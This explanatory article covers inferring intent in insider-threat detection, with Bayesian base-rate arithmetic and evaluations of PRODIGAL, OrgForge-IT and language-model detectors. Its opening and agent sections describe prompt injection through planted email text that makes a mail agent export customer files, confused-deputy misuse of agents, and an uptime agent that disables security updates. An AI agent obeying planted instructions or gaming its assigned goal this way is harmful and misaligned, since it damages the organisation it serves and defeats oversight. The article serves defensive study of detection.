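# Inferring intent in AI-based threat detection, for employees and AI agents

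## Rules, behavioural baselines and intent: how the three approaches differ

Threat detection looks for attacks and misuse in the records of what people and programs do on computer systems, such as logins, file transfers, emails, commands and database queries. Most detection software looks for actions that somebody has forbidden in advance or that are unusual for the account performing them. Both methods work fairly well against outsiders, who generally have to breach a defence to get in. They work much less well against insiders, meaning people or AI agents that already have legitimate access to an organisation's systems. (An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and using software tools over several steps.) An insider can do serious harm through steps that are each permitted. Since 2025, security companies and AI laboratories have increasingly tried to catch such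 cases through intent inference, which means estimating which goal best explains a series of actions, words or reasoning steps.

### One export, three explanations

Suppose an account in a company's sales department copies 40,000 customer files to an external storage service late one evening. The account has permission to read and export the files, so access controls don't block the transfer.

The company may be changing suppliers, and a manager may have told the employee to move the records to the new system overnight. The employee may instead have accepted a job with a competitor and want the customer list before resigning on Friday. Or the employee could be at home asleep while an AI agent that sorts the department's mail under the same account copies the files, because one of the evening's messages contained a sentence, written for the agent, telling it to send them to a certain address.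 This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the agent takes it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar attack in which phishing emails carry prompts that lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

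Rule-based detection raises an alert when an action matches a pattern defined in advance as forbidden or malicious. If the company has a rule against sending more than 10,000 files to outside addresses, the alert goes off under all three explanations. If its only rule concerns accounts without export permission, there is no alert under any of them.

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of what a person, agent or peer group normally does. Anomaly detection raises an alert when new activity differs from the baseline, whatever the reason. If this account usually exports a few hundred files a day, the alert goes off, again under all three explanations. If the account belongs to a team that moves large batches every week, there is no alert, even when the export is theft.

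Intent inference needs evidence from outside the export. This includes whether a change ticket, the internal form that authorises a piece of technical work, names these files and this destination, and whether the copying stopped at the files on the ticket or continued into the price lists. It also includes whether the employee had spent the week writing to the competitor, or whether the agent opened a message containing the destination address a second before the export began. Each answer changes how likely the different explanations are. The result is a set of probabilities, which may validly stay close together when the evidence is thin.

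### What rules and baselines measure

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes rules and baselines under the names signature detection and anomaly detection. By then, researchers had been suggesting for over a decade that a complete system should combine the two. A signature is a rule because the designer decides beforehand what behaviour is undesirable. Signature systems promptly catch known attacks and breaches of any policy that can be written down, but they have difficulty with attacks nobody has described yet. In trials that Lincoln Labs ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, their detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. A designer can loosen a signature to cover more variants of an attack, but then it also matches more harmless activity.

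Rules can miss attacks that are new, but insiders pose a further difficulty because some employees export customer files as part of their job. A rule strict enough to stop an employee from stealing those files also blocks an authorised data migration. The company then has to write exceptions, which may well cover a thief who has the right job title.

The standard form of the behavioural baseline comes from Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning hypothesised that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of it, so abnormal use can reveal the exploitation. The model builds profiles of how subjects (typically users) behave towards objects (files, programs, devices), using counts of events, the time between them and the resources they consume. One of its statistical tests takes the mean and standard deviation of past observations and marks a new observation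 as abnormal when it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of observations lie that far out, whatever their distribution, so the limit is 6.25% when *d* = 4.

If the sales account exports 200 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 50, the evening's export of 40,000 files is 796 standard deviations above the mean. The deviation is the same whether the employee is stealing the files or following orders.

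For this reason an anomaly is not evidence of a motive. The baseline estimates how improbable such an export is, given the account's past. It does not measure how often thieves make exports like this one, or how often people on assigned migrations do, and without both frequencies an analyst cannot infer theft from an unusual export. Quarter-ends, promotions, new projects and sick colleagues all produce unusual days, presumably many more than theft does.

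Baselines also miss some misuse. An employee who copies 150 files a day for a year never departs from the baseline, and Axelsson warns that an attacker can gradually train the system to treat misuse as normal. But he also says that anomaly detection, unlike rules, could catch abuses of legitimate privilege that are hard to define in a policy. Denning had hoped for the same thing. Her example of a leaking insider is someone who logs in at odd hours or sends documents to a remote printer he does not normally use. Commercial products such as Microsoft Purview still build on that idea, now for AI agents as well as employees.

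### Intent inference as Bayesian reasoning

The missing frequencies have a natural place in Bayes' theorem. For a goal *G* and a series of observed actions *A*,

P(*G* | *A*) ∝ P(*G*) × P(*A* | *G*)

To calculate the probability of each candidate goal given the actions, an analyst multiplies the goal's prior probability, which is its probability before anyone looked at the actions, by the probability of those actions if that were the goal. The analyst then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

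With only two candidate explanations, theft and innocent work, odds are easier to use. Each signal multiplies the prior odds of theft against innocent work by a likelihood ratio, which is the signal's probability under theft divided by its probability under innocent work. In an example with invented figures, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and there are three signals from the evening in question. The export is far larger than usual (likelihood ratio 20), it happens outside working hours (5), and it goes to a destination the account has never used (10).

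1/1,000 × 20 × 5 × 10 = 1

The three signals together make the odds of theft even, a probability of 50%. The strongest signal, the size of the export, would have left the odds at 1 to 50 on its own.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the signals are independent once the goal is fixed, meaning that seeing one does not change the chance of seeing the others. That is doubtful here. Suppose late hours have a ratio of 5 because half of all thefts happen at night, compared with a tenth of innocent activity. Most innocent exports of 40,000 files are migrations and backups, which people schedule at night, when the systems are idle. If half of these very large innocent exports also happen at night, the late hour adds nothing once the size is known, and its ratio drops from 5 to 1. The ratio for a new destination falls too, since a migration usually goes somewhere new. If 60% of thefts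 use a new destination, and so do 30% of large innocent exports at night, that ratio drops from 10 to 2.

1/1,000 × 20 × 1 × 2 = 1/25

The probability of theft is now about 4% instead of 50%, based on the same observations. Multiplying signals as if they were independent overstates the evidence for theft when those signals tend to occur together in innocent work. In extreme cases, such as number of files, gigabytes and minutes of transfer, the three signals are really measurements of the same thing.

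The error comes from the category "innocent work", which groups an ordinary Tuesday with a supplier migration. The evening's export looks very suspicious compared with an ordinary Tuesday's work. However, an alarming action is not evidence of theft if an innocent explanation makes it equally likely. The export's size, hour and destination are about as likely in a migration as in a theft, so they barely help distinguish the two. More mundane evidence does: whether a ticket exists, whether the files match it, and whether the new supplier owns the storage account.

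The list of candidate goals therefore matters as much as the arithmetic. If an analyst weighs theft against migration and never considers that the agent may have followed a planted instruction, the formula divides all the probability between those two goals. When the analyst finds no ticket for a migration, the probability of theft rises, and the employee who was asleep at home comes under suspicion for what the agent did.

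The formula's weakness is that its likelihood ratios are hard to estimate. A company with one confirmed theft in its history cannot estimate how often thieves work at night. Axelsson admits that the basic probabilities in his calculations are subjective and asks for measurements to replace them. A language model that reads an activity log and returns the word "suspicious" may not have computed any ratio. A reviewer can still use the formula to check that judgement by asking which rival goals the model considered and whether the evidence it cites would look any different under them.

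### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

The result in the example depends heavily on the prior of 1 to 1,000, which reflects the base rate, the share of all people or sessions examined that are malicious. People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge an alarm, and Axelsson illustrates the mistake with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the people who have the disease.

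Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 10 of them malicious. Its detector has a recall of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of real threats, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of harmless cases. It flags 9 of the malicious employees and about 100 of the other 9,990. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, is therefore 9 out of about 109, or about 8%.

The odds give the same result. An alarm from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 90, which is the recall divided by the false-positive rate. Multiplying the prior odds of 10 to 9,990 by 90 gives about 1 to 11, so a person on the list is probably innocent even though a ratio of 90 is strong evidence by most standards.

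The numbers are less favourable for agents, because a company can run far more agent sessions than it has employees. If there are still 10 bad cases but the total grows to a million sessions, only one session in 100,000 is bad.

| Cases examined | Real threats | False-positive rate | Real threats flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees | 10 | 1% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
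| 1,000,000 agent sessions | 10 | 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | about 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 agent sessions | 10 | 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |

To get back to a precision of only 8%, the detector has to flag harmless cases a hundred times less often. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only one real case to the list. Axelsson likewise concludes that intrusion detection systems in general are limited much more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks.

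Axelsson's example is a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches everything needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate but a recall of 70%, about 58% of alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect recall, and he expects that nobody will be paying attention by then. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

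When he compared these requirements with published test results, the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some signature detectors came close to what was needed. Those scores are for 1990s detectors and don't apply to current products, but his argument still does. So does his remark that faster computers would produce more audit data without a matching rise in intrusions. Agent sessions also add audit data in this way, but attacks on them may not stay rare. An attacker can easily send the same planted instruction to thousands of agents, which would raise the base rate.

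A list of flagged employees may still be useful when only 8% of them are real threats. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that hackers are so rare among users that a user flagged by even a good system may still be more likely not to be one. Acting on every signal is then expensive, and ignoring them all makes the system pointless, so the paper analyses intermediate policies based on waiting times. Another option is to check the flagged names a second time. Suppose an independent review of the 109 names keeps 90% of the real threats and wrongly keeps 10% of the others. About 8 malicious employees and 10 innocent ones remain, and precision rises from 8% to about 45%. The review has to use different evidence from the original alarm, or the correlation problem returns. When the subjects are employees, another drawback is that somebody has to look into the affairs of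 about 100 people who did nothing wrong, which the precision figure doesn't measure.

One reasonable objection to applying Axelsson's figures to insiders, a version of which he raises himself, is that his calculation treats each small batch of records as a separate event to judge. Somebody using another user's identity may leave traces over days or weeks, and a detector that accumulates evidence over that period could reach much higher likelihood ratios than one that judges a single moment. This is the best statistical argument for intent inference, which works on series of actions, but it depends on each new action adding evidence that the earlier ones did not provide.

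### Malicious, negligent, deceived and compromised insiders

So far, theft has been the only explanation in which a person causes harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes several others. It separates intentional threats from unintentional ones, and divides the unintentional into negligence, where somebody knows the policy and ignores it, and accidents, such as mistyping an email address or opening an infected attachment in a phishing email. It also lists collusive threats, in which an insider works with an outsider, and third-party threats from contractors and vendors.

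Security Magazine has a shorter list of malicious, negligent and compromised insiders. An insider is compromised when an attacker has taken over their credentials or devices. Neither list is quite enough for inferring intent, because both leave out the insider who personally and deliberately performs the harmful act but has been deceived about its purpose. Sorting cases by whose goal explains the action gives four types.

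A malicious insider has a harmful goal and acts on it. A negligent insider has an ordinary goal, such as finishing a report at home, but causes harm through carelessness. A deceived insider also has an ordinary goal, but has been tricked into pursuing it in a way that helps an attacker. For example, a finance clerk who pays a forged invoice is trying to pay a supplier. A compromised insider's goals do not explain the activity on their account, because someone else is using it. Some cases fall between these types, such as a blackmailed employee who knows what a data export is for but does not want to carry it out.

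The four can leave nearly identical logs but call for quite different responses. A company might dismiss the malicious employee, retrain the negligent one, warn the deceived one and look for the deceiver, and reset the compromised one's password. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint says it is extremely hard to tell malice, a simple mistake and a compromised account apart when the credentials are legitimate. In the same article, Mika Aalto of Hoxhunt describes the search as one for "needles in boxes of needles". Both work for companies that sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but the base-rate arithmetic supports their claim.

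Agents also fit the scheme, though awkwardly. The agent that obeyed the planted email is a deceived insider, because it used its own credentials and tools to pursue a goal supplied by an outsider. If a thief had stolen the agent's access keys and run the export directly, the agent would be a compromised insider. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors use "compromised" more loosely, for any agent an attacker has turned, and warn that such an agent can extract data or disable defences while appearing to function normally. Their guidance includes the example of a procurement agent with excessive privileges, which an attacker steers into changing contracts and approving payments. In this pattern, known as the "confused deputy", the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity did perform each action.

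The person and the agent in one incident can also fall under different types. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Anyone who looks only at the agent will see a tool carrying out a maintenance request. To see the harmful goal, they must also look at the employee who made the request.

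CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld points out that this does not address the risk from AI systems that themselves have access.

### What "intent" means for an agent

An employee's intent is a state of mind, and the records are indirect evidence of it. Whether a language model has anything comparable is an open question, but threat detection does not have to settle it. For an AI agent, intent can mean the goal that best explains and predicts its actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. For example, assuming that a chess program is trying to capture the queen can help an observer predict its moves.

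Almost any log can fit a malicious explanation after the event, so a proposed goal should also predict actions nobody has looked at yet. If the mail agent's goal was still to sort the department's mail, it should return to sorting, and the export should have some connection with that task. If its effective goal had become delivering customer files to the address in the email, it should try another route when the first upload fails. An investigator can't rerun an employee's week, but can test the agent by rerunning it on the same inbox without the suspicious message. If the agent no longer exports the files, the message explains the export.

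The literature also uses "intent" in a second sense, which is easily confused with this one. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent's behaviour with an "Intent Profile", extracted from trusted sources that state the agent's purpose, and calls any departure from the profile "Intent Drift". Intent in this sense is what the people who deployed the agent want it to do, and it is a standard for judging behaviour. Intent in the first sense is the goal that best explains what the agent did. Detection needs both, since an alarm is justified when the inferred goal differs from the assigned one. The paper assumes that the trusted sources are authentic but not that they are complete or consistent, which seems wise because people rarely list everything an agent should not do.

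The same paper distinguishes an adversary who explicitly aims to compromise security, such as by stealing data, from one who only repurposes an agent, for instance by getting it to use its authorised tools for an unauthorised purpose. It puts requests that fall outside the agent's job but involve no adversary in a separate class, which a protective system has to tell apart from attacks. For example, a customer who asks a billing agent for a recipe departs from the profile but poses no threat.

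An agent's inferred goal can differ from its assigned one even without an attacker. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes goal hijacking, in which an adversary redirects the agent, from specification gaming, in which the agent satisfies the measure of success while violating the intent behind it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. The goal "keep the machine running no matter what" predicts that behaviour better than "look after the machine". An investigator who knows only about hijacking would search the agent's inputs for a planted instruction and find none.

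Sometimes no goal explains the recorded actions. The agencies also describe a group of agents that, because of a small flaw in how they coordinate, keep replanning and handing one another ambiguous subtasks until the traffic strains the system. This is better explained as a fault, though in the logs it could look like a deliberate attempt to overload the system. A method that must name a goal for every series of actions will get such cases wrong. The text a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts is a kind of evidence that employees do not offer, but it may not reveal the goal behind the action.

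## Searching employees' activity records: PRODIGAL and OrgForge-IT

Most of the evidence about employees' goals comes from what they did on their computers. One of the largest early attempts to find insiders in such records was Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a $35 million programme that DARPA ran from 2011 to 2014. DARPA wanted to be warned when a healthy soldier was becoming homicidal or suicidal, a loyal employee was turning malicious, or an official was misusing access to pass on secrets. It had in mind the recent cases of Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, and Chelsea Manning, an intelligence analyst who used her valid access to give classified files to WikiLeaks.

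All of these involve a change in what somebody wants, which a log of files and logins shows only indirectly. PRODIGAL, a $9 million project within ADAMS, tested something narrower, mainly whether software could find people stealing company files. The defence contractor SAIC built it with four universities. It was meant to give counterintelligence analysts the five most serious threats each day.

### Real employees, invented thefts

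In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator, Goldberg and colleagues tested PRODIGAL on two months of records from about 5,500 people at a company they could not name. SureView, a commercial program on each workstation, recorded logins, file accesses, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing. It captured about 1,000 actions per person per day, or about 5.5 million a day across the group. The team replaced user identities with codes and worked in a closed facility.

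The records contained no known thefts, so an independent red team, a group that plays the attacker, added them. The CERT security division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute led the team, which wrote scenarios from case studies of real insiders and inserted the corresponding actions into the records of real employees whose normal work fit the scenario. In the main scenario, three colleagues plot over instant messages and email to steal intellectual property and start their own company. In another, users get around SureView's data collection. The researchers received the answer key only after they had produced their results.

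A user-day is one person's activity on one day. In September 2012 the red team altered the records for 98 user-days across 13 users, and in October it altered those for 44 user-days across 6 users. Overall, about 0.08% of user-days were malicious.

The great strength of this design is that the innocent activity is real, including any odd hours and rushed projects at the company that autumn. But the thefts are invented, and the researchers treated everything the red team hadn't added as legitimate. If there was a real thief at the company, detecting them would have counted as a false alarm. Senator and colleagues consider the assumption safe because real cases are so rare.

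### Indicators, anomalies and scenarios

A retired US intelligence officer helped the team decide what to measure, starting from insiders' goals. In his scheme, an insider aims to destroy information or systems, misuse or corrupt them, or steal, and goes through five stages, from exploration to escape. The team turned this scheme into more than 100 features, such as the number of attachments a person sent or the share of their file activity that involved removable drives.

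PRODIGAL used these features in three ways. Indicators are single measurements known or suspected to accompany insider misuse, such as heavy copying to removable drives. Anomaly detectors look for unusual combinations across many features. Scenario detectors compare activity with a pattern written for a particular type of insider, such as a saboteur, a fraudster or an "ambitious leader" who recruits colleagues to steal intellectual property and set up a competitor.

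The ambitious-leader detector keeps only the user-days with enough file activity. It adds each person's file features to those of the colleagues they exchange instant messages with, then converts the totals into ratios so that groups of different sizes are comparable. Next, it compares the people with the highest levels of file access with one another. Finally, it counts phrases in their messages that fit such a plot and combines the count with the anomaly score. This is a simple form of intent inference because the detector starts with a goal and measures how well several people's actions fit it.

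The strongest anomaly detector in these tests, relational pseudo-anomaly detection (RPAD), looks for unusual combinations of features rather than for any particular goal. It creates fake user-days by drawing each feature separately from the real data, which breaks the normal relationships between features. A fake day might combine hundreds of print jobs with almost no file activity. RPAD then trains a classifier to distinguish real days from fake ones, and gives a high anomaly score to real days that resemble the fakes.

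The table shows how many malicious user-days each detector placed near the top of its list. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious user-day ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Detector and month | AUC | Malicious days in first 50 | In first 500 | In first 5,000 | Total malicious days |
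|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious leader, September | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 | 98 |
| RPAD, September | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 | 98 |
| File indicator, September | 0.881 | 0 | 17 | 54 | 98 |
| Ambitious leader, October | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 44 |
| RPAD, October | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 | 44 |
| File indicator, October | 0.874 | 0 | 2 | 31 | 44 |

RPAD has clearly the highest AUC of the three, but an analyst reads the list from the top. RPAD's first 500 user-days in September included only 3 malicious ones, a precision of 0.6%, compared with 43, or 8.6%, for the ambitious-leader detector. RPAD does better further down the list because the ambitious-leader detector missed 33 malicious days that didn't fit its assumptions. A correct guess about the goal moves only the cases that fit it to the top of the list.

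A detector built for the wrong scenario is of little use. The fraudster detector, which looks for a different kind of crime, had none of September's 98 malicious days in its first 500 results. The researchers were lucky that the red team's main plot closely resembled the one the ambitious-leader detector was built for, except that nobody was clearly in charge. They didn't know this beforehand, but both sides had drawn on documented insider cases, so some resemblance was likely. Young, Memory and colleagues later tried to reduce the reliance on guessing the right scenario. They ran a combination of unsupervised detectors over eight months of real activity, against scenarios that the developers had not contemplated, and report in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that they detected a large variety of them.

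The highest scores are also partly due to luck, because the team ran 484 experiments on only two months of data. RPAD's consistency across both months is more convincing than either score alone. As Senator and colleagues note, the measurements are also only as good as the cases inserted. An indicator based on web use scored 0.477 in September, slightly worse than guessing, because the thieves in the invented scenario rarely used the web.

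One finding does favour automated search over a short list of warning signs. RPAD's September AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793 when the team removed the 29 features that varied least across all user-days. An analyst watching only a few obvious signs would have missed these features, which were useful in combination even though each was uninformative by itself.

At five cases a day, 100 cases take 20 working days. The first 100 user-days on the ambitious-leader detector's September list included 12 malicious ones, and the first 100 on RPAD's included 2. Senator and colleagues say the system was not ready for deployment. They wanted personnel records, project assignments and working hours, which could explain why an innocent person had an unusual day. They also wanted anomalies explained in terms an analyst could understand.

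### CERT's data and OrgForge-IT's simulated company

Since ADAMS ended, language models have become able to read logs, messages and work tickets together without a specialist having to design a feature for every warning sign. Researchers have also largely moved to synthetic data. PRODIGAL's database stayed in its closed facility, so outsiders could not repeat the tests, but CERT publishes synthetic datasets that anyone can use. Release 5.2 simulates 2,000 employees over 18 months, with about 80 million log entries and 99 malicious insiders across four scenarios: a data leak, two versions of intellectual-property theft and IT sabotage.

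There is a good case for using synthetic data, because real incidents are few, employers tend to keep them confidential, and activity logs contain a lot about people who did nothing wrong. Even with real records from 5,500 people, PRODIGAL's researchers had no confirmed theft to study. Researchers also know who is guilty in a simulation, whereas a suspicion in a real company may never be proven, even with more access to its records.

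Language models could write a new dataset from scratch, but they make factual mistakes. For example, a chat thread might put an incident at 3am while a work ticket puts it at 9am (Flynt, 2026). A detector might flag the contradiction as suspicious when it is only an error in the data. To avoid this, *OrgForge-IT*, released in March 2026, uses an ordinary Python program to decide every event. Language models only write the messages and tickets that describe the events, and can't alter the event log. The program labels harmful actions as it creates them and stores the labels in a separate file that the detectors don't see.

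The simulation covers 51 days and produces 2,904 records, of which 106 belong to harmful behaviour. Three employees out of about 50 cause trouble:

- Jordan is negligent and leaves a secret, such as a password or an access key, in the description of a code change.
- Tasha is disgruntled, reads other departments' tickets and logs in at odd hours.
- Jax is malicious. He copies files in bulk, compresses them and moves them to a cloud folder over several days, emails company data to a private address, and gets into a colleague's account after a phone call.

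Flynt put ten language models through the same procedure. Each model first reads records from before anyone has misbehaved, so any alarm it raises is false. For triage, it reads the later records a week at a time and escalates anyone who shows at least two suspicious signals. It then investigates each escalated person, using their full timeline and chat messages, and returns a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat, with supporting evidence.

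In the innocent period, eight of the ten models flagged about one of the 48 employees, while Llama 4 Maverick flagged three and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. At triage, Llama 3.3 escalated 41 people, only two of whom were real threats. The investigation then cleared nearly everyone, so Llama 3.3's final verdicts were as accurate as those of DeepSeek v3.2, which had escalated three people. A real company using Llama 3.3 would have had to investigate most of its staff to reach the same result.

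Flynt scores the verdicts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.0 and the other eight models scored 0.80. All ten models identified Tasha and Jax, but those eight also wrongly accused Chris, which reduced their precision to two out of three. Flynt ran the two top models twice and got the same verdicts, but on the same simulated data, so the ranking still depends on one judgement about one simulated employee.

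### Chris and the phone call

On day 19, Jax phones Chris. Seventeen minutes later, somebody logs in to Chris's account from a Mac on a home internet connection, using a one-time code. Chris normally logs in with a phone on the company network and approves the login through a push notification. He keeps logging in this way that day, while the other session is open.

All ten models connected the phone call with the strange login, but eight still classified Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. Mistral Large and GLM-5 listed the phone scam among Chris's own behaviours, as if he had carried it out. DeepSeek labelled him a victim of social engineering but still marked him suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that all his other logins that day came from his usual device, but this did not change its verdict.

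Eight of the nine models mistook evidence about Chris's account for evidence about Chris. A strange device on a home connection is about as likely if he is stealing data as if somebody else has taken over his account, so it barely helps decide between the two explanations. Two simultaneous sessions with incompatible devices, just after a call from Jax, are much more likely if two people are using the account. Opus, the ninth model, used this argument to clear Chris.

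Part of the problem may be that none of the available verdicts fits an innocent person whose account was stolen. A security team should lock Chris's account immediately, so a model that marks him suspicious is not entirely wrong about what to do. The model could recommend a password reset in a separate field, but the F1 score depends on the verdict. Separate verdicts on the account and the person would show whether these eight models misunderstood the attack or understood it but had no suitable verdict to choose.

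All ten models noticed the attack, but the simulated login record made this easier. One field states that a phone call preceded the login, and another gives the interval in minutes. Few real login systems would supply that connection, and an investigator would have to search everyone's calls and logins to find it.

### Jordan and the single signal

Triage escalates only people with at least two signals. Jordan's mistake is one event in one place, so the rule filters him out before any model investigates him. His mistake should be the easiest to catch, because he doesn't try to hide it and anyone who can read the code change can copy the secret.

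The rule requires two signals because about 96% of the records are harmless, and if a single odd event were enough, most escalations would concern innocent people. This works for Tasha and Jax, who pursue a goal through several actions, but not for Jordan, who has no harmful goal and so leaves no series of actions to find. An exposed key is dangerous whatever the reason for it, and a simple rule that searches for keys will catch it without inferring intent.

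Flynt therefore runs a separate scanner for exposed secrets alongside triage. The main scores still leave Jordan out and cover only the disgruntled and malicious employees. If Jordan counted and triage were the only way to start an investigation, the best models' F1 would drop from 1.0 to 0.80, because they would find only two of the three troublesome employees.

The same threshold could also miss an employee who stole data the way Jax did but did little else suspicious. Jax's bulk copying, compression and transfer happen on different days and can fall into different weekly windows, and no single step reaches two signals. Triage caught him because he was doing several other suspicious things. Once investigators had his full timeline, all ten models reconstructed the theft, again with some help from the data, because the last step contains a field pointing back to the day of the first.

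### Adding goals and risk scores

An obvious next step is to give the detector an explicit representation of what each employee wants. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, tried this in a system they first posted in January and revised in September. (SIEM software collects an organisation's logs and combines them into alerts.) They simulated 42 people, 8 of them malicious, and used a "theory of mind" program that infers people's beliefs, goals and plans from their actions. The intent signal for person *i* at time *t* is the probability of the likeliest goal *g* given the actions *o* so far:

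τ = max P(*g* | *o*)

The formula doesn't distinguish harmful goals from innocent ones. If the list of goals includes innocent ones, an employee who is obviously doing her job could score as high as an obvious thief. If the list has only harmful goals, all the probability is assigned to them, even when the employee is innocent. The system partly compensates by multiplying the signal by 0.85 for each approved event that offers a harmless explanation.

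The researchers compared four versions. The first used rules and baselines. The second added the intent signal and email analysis. The third added further checks, such as comparison with colleagues in the same role, and an "evidence gate", which confirms an alert only when there are at least two types of evidence and their combined weight is high enough. The fourth added an email classifier trained on messages from the energy company Enron.

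| Version | False confirmed alerts per run | Share of insiders found | Average time to detection (simulation steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and baselines | 33.7 | 95% | 20 |
| With intent and email signals | 49.3 | 100% | 16 |
| With evidence gate | 0.2 | 84% | 53 |
| With Enron email classifier | 0.0 | 90% | 83 |

Adding intent and email signals increased the number of false alerts but concentrated them on fewer people. The reported precision implies that the number of innocent people with a confirmed alert fell from about 11 of 34 to about 5. The evidence gate and its accompanying checks then removed nearly all the false alerts, but the system took longer to confirm a threat and missed some insiders, the same trade-off as in Jordan's case.

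The theory-of-mind program's contribution is unknown because the researchers never switched it off while keeping everything else the same, and they claim no separate effect for it. The simulation also suited the program unusually well, because the simulated people act on explicit goals and plans, which the program is designed to recover. Real employees may have mixed motives or no plan.

Kausar and colleagues also tested the method on an outside dataset, CERT's release 4.2. It has no record of anyone's inner goals, so they replaced the intent signal with evidence from sequences of actions. The evidence gate reduced false positives from 79.72 to 6.32 user-days per day of monitoring. They call CERT a real enterprise dataset, but it is synthetic, so the result shows only that the method carries over from one simulation to another. The email classifier transferred poorly even between collections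 of text. On 2,000 invented emails about building operations, it flagged either none or all of them, depending on the threshold carried over from the earlier work.

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, August 2026) adds a scoring step between the log and the verdict. One language model reads a window of ten consecutive events and gives it 17 risk scores between 0 and 1, for things like use of USB drives, access to sensitive files or activity that doesn't match the person's job. In some tests it is also given the three most similar earlier windows from the same user. A second model reads the scores in order, without the original log, and marks each window as benign or malicious. The scores at least let an analyst see what the verdict is based on.

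On CERT's release 5.2, the best combination of models had a recall of 94.47%, a precision of 48.55% and an F1 of 64.14%. But 46% of the windows in the test were malicious, so a program that flagged every window would have an F1 of about 63%. The reported rates imply that the best combination wrongly flagged about 4,400 of the 5,161 benign windows, or 86%. Another combination flagged 3,447 of them with access to the user's earlier activity and 4,490 without it. That access prevented about 1,000 false alarms, yet F1 was higher without it, because F1 does not count benign windows correctly left unflagged. The authors also report a measure that is zero for any program giving the same answer every time. Their best result is 0.146 on a scale that runs to 1, so the risk scores carry some information, but not much.

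Every window in this test came from one of the 99 insiders, mostly from shortly before, during or after their main period of misconduct. The results therefore concern when a known insider misbehaved, and don't measure how often the system would accuse someone who never misbehaved.

### Why synthetic data makes detection look easier

The share of malicious cases in these tests is far higher than any employer should expect.

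| Test | Malicious share of people | Malicious share of records examined |
|---|---|---|
| PRODIGAL | about 0.2% | about 0.08% of user-days |
| OrgForge-IT | about 6% | 3.6% of log records |
| Kausar and colleagues, own simulation | 19% | not given |
| Kausar and colleagues, CERT 4.2 | about 28% | 1.26% of user-days |
| Alghamdi and colleagues, CERT 5.2 | 100% | 46% of ten-event windows |

The 28% share of insiders is an inference. Release 4.2 has 70 insiders, and the published recall figures fit a subset of 252 users that includes all of them. If that is right, the system found 57 insiders and wrongly flagged 42 of the 182 innocent users, which gives the reported precision of 58%. In the earlier example of 10,000 employees with 10 insiders, the same rates would produce a list of about 2,300 people, 8 of them guilty.

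The rarity of insiders also makes accuracy (the share of all cases classified correctly) a poor measure. In the same subset, a program that never raised an alarm would classify 98.7% of user-days correctly.

Detection on CERT's data is also easy because the insiders follow a handful of published scripts, and designers can build detectors around them. Alghamdi and colleagues chose their 17 indicators so that every scenario in the documentation would be visible through at least one. They compare this to the knowledge of likely threats that goes into any detection rule. The comparison is fair, but a real company does not know in advance exactly which attacks it will face. Flynt cites a comparison from the developers of Chimera, another simulated dataset, which has 15 types of insider attack. Existing detectors had an average F1 of 0.99 on CERT's data and 0.83 on Chimera's.

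Simulated innocent people are probably too simple as well. Their unusual days come only from events the programmer thought to include, which may leave out a merger, a broken laptop or a colleague's long illness. Such events can make an honest employee look like a thief. PRODIGAL's data included them but offered no way to explain them. A useful compromise might be to publish more simulations that deliberately include suspicious but innocent behaviour, of which Chris's account is a small example.

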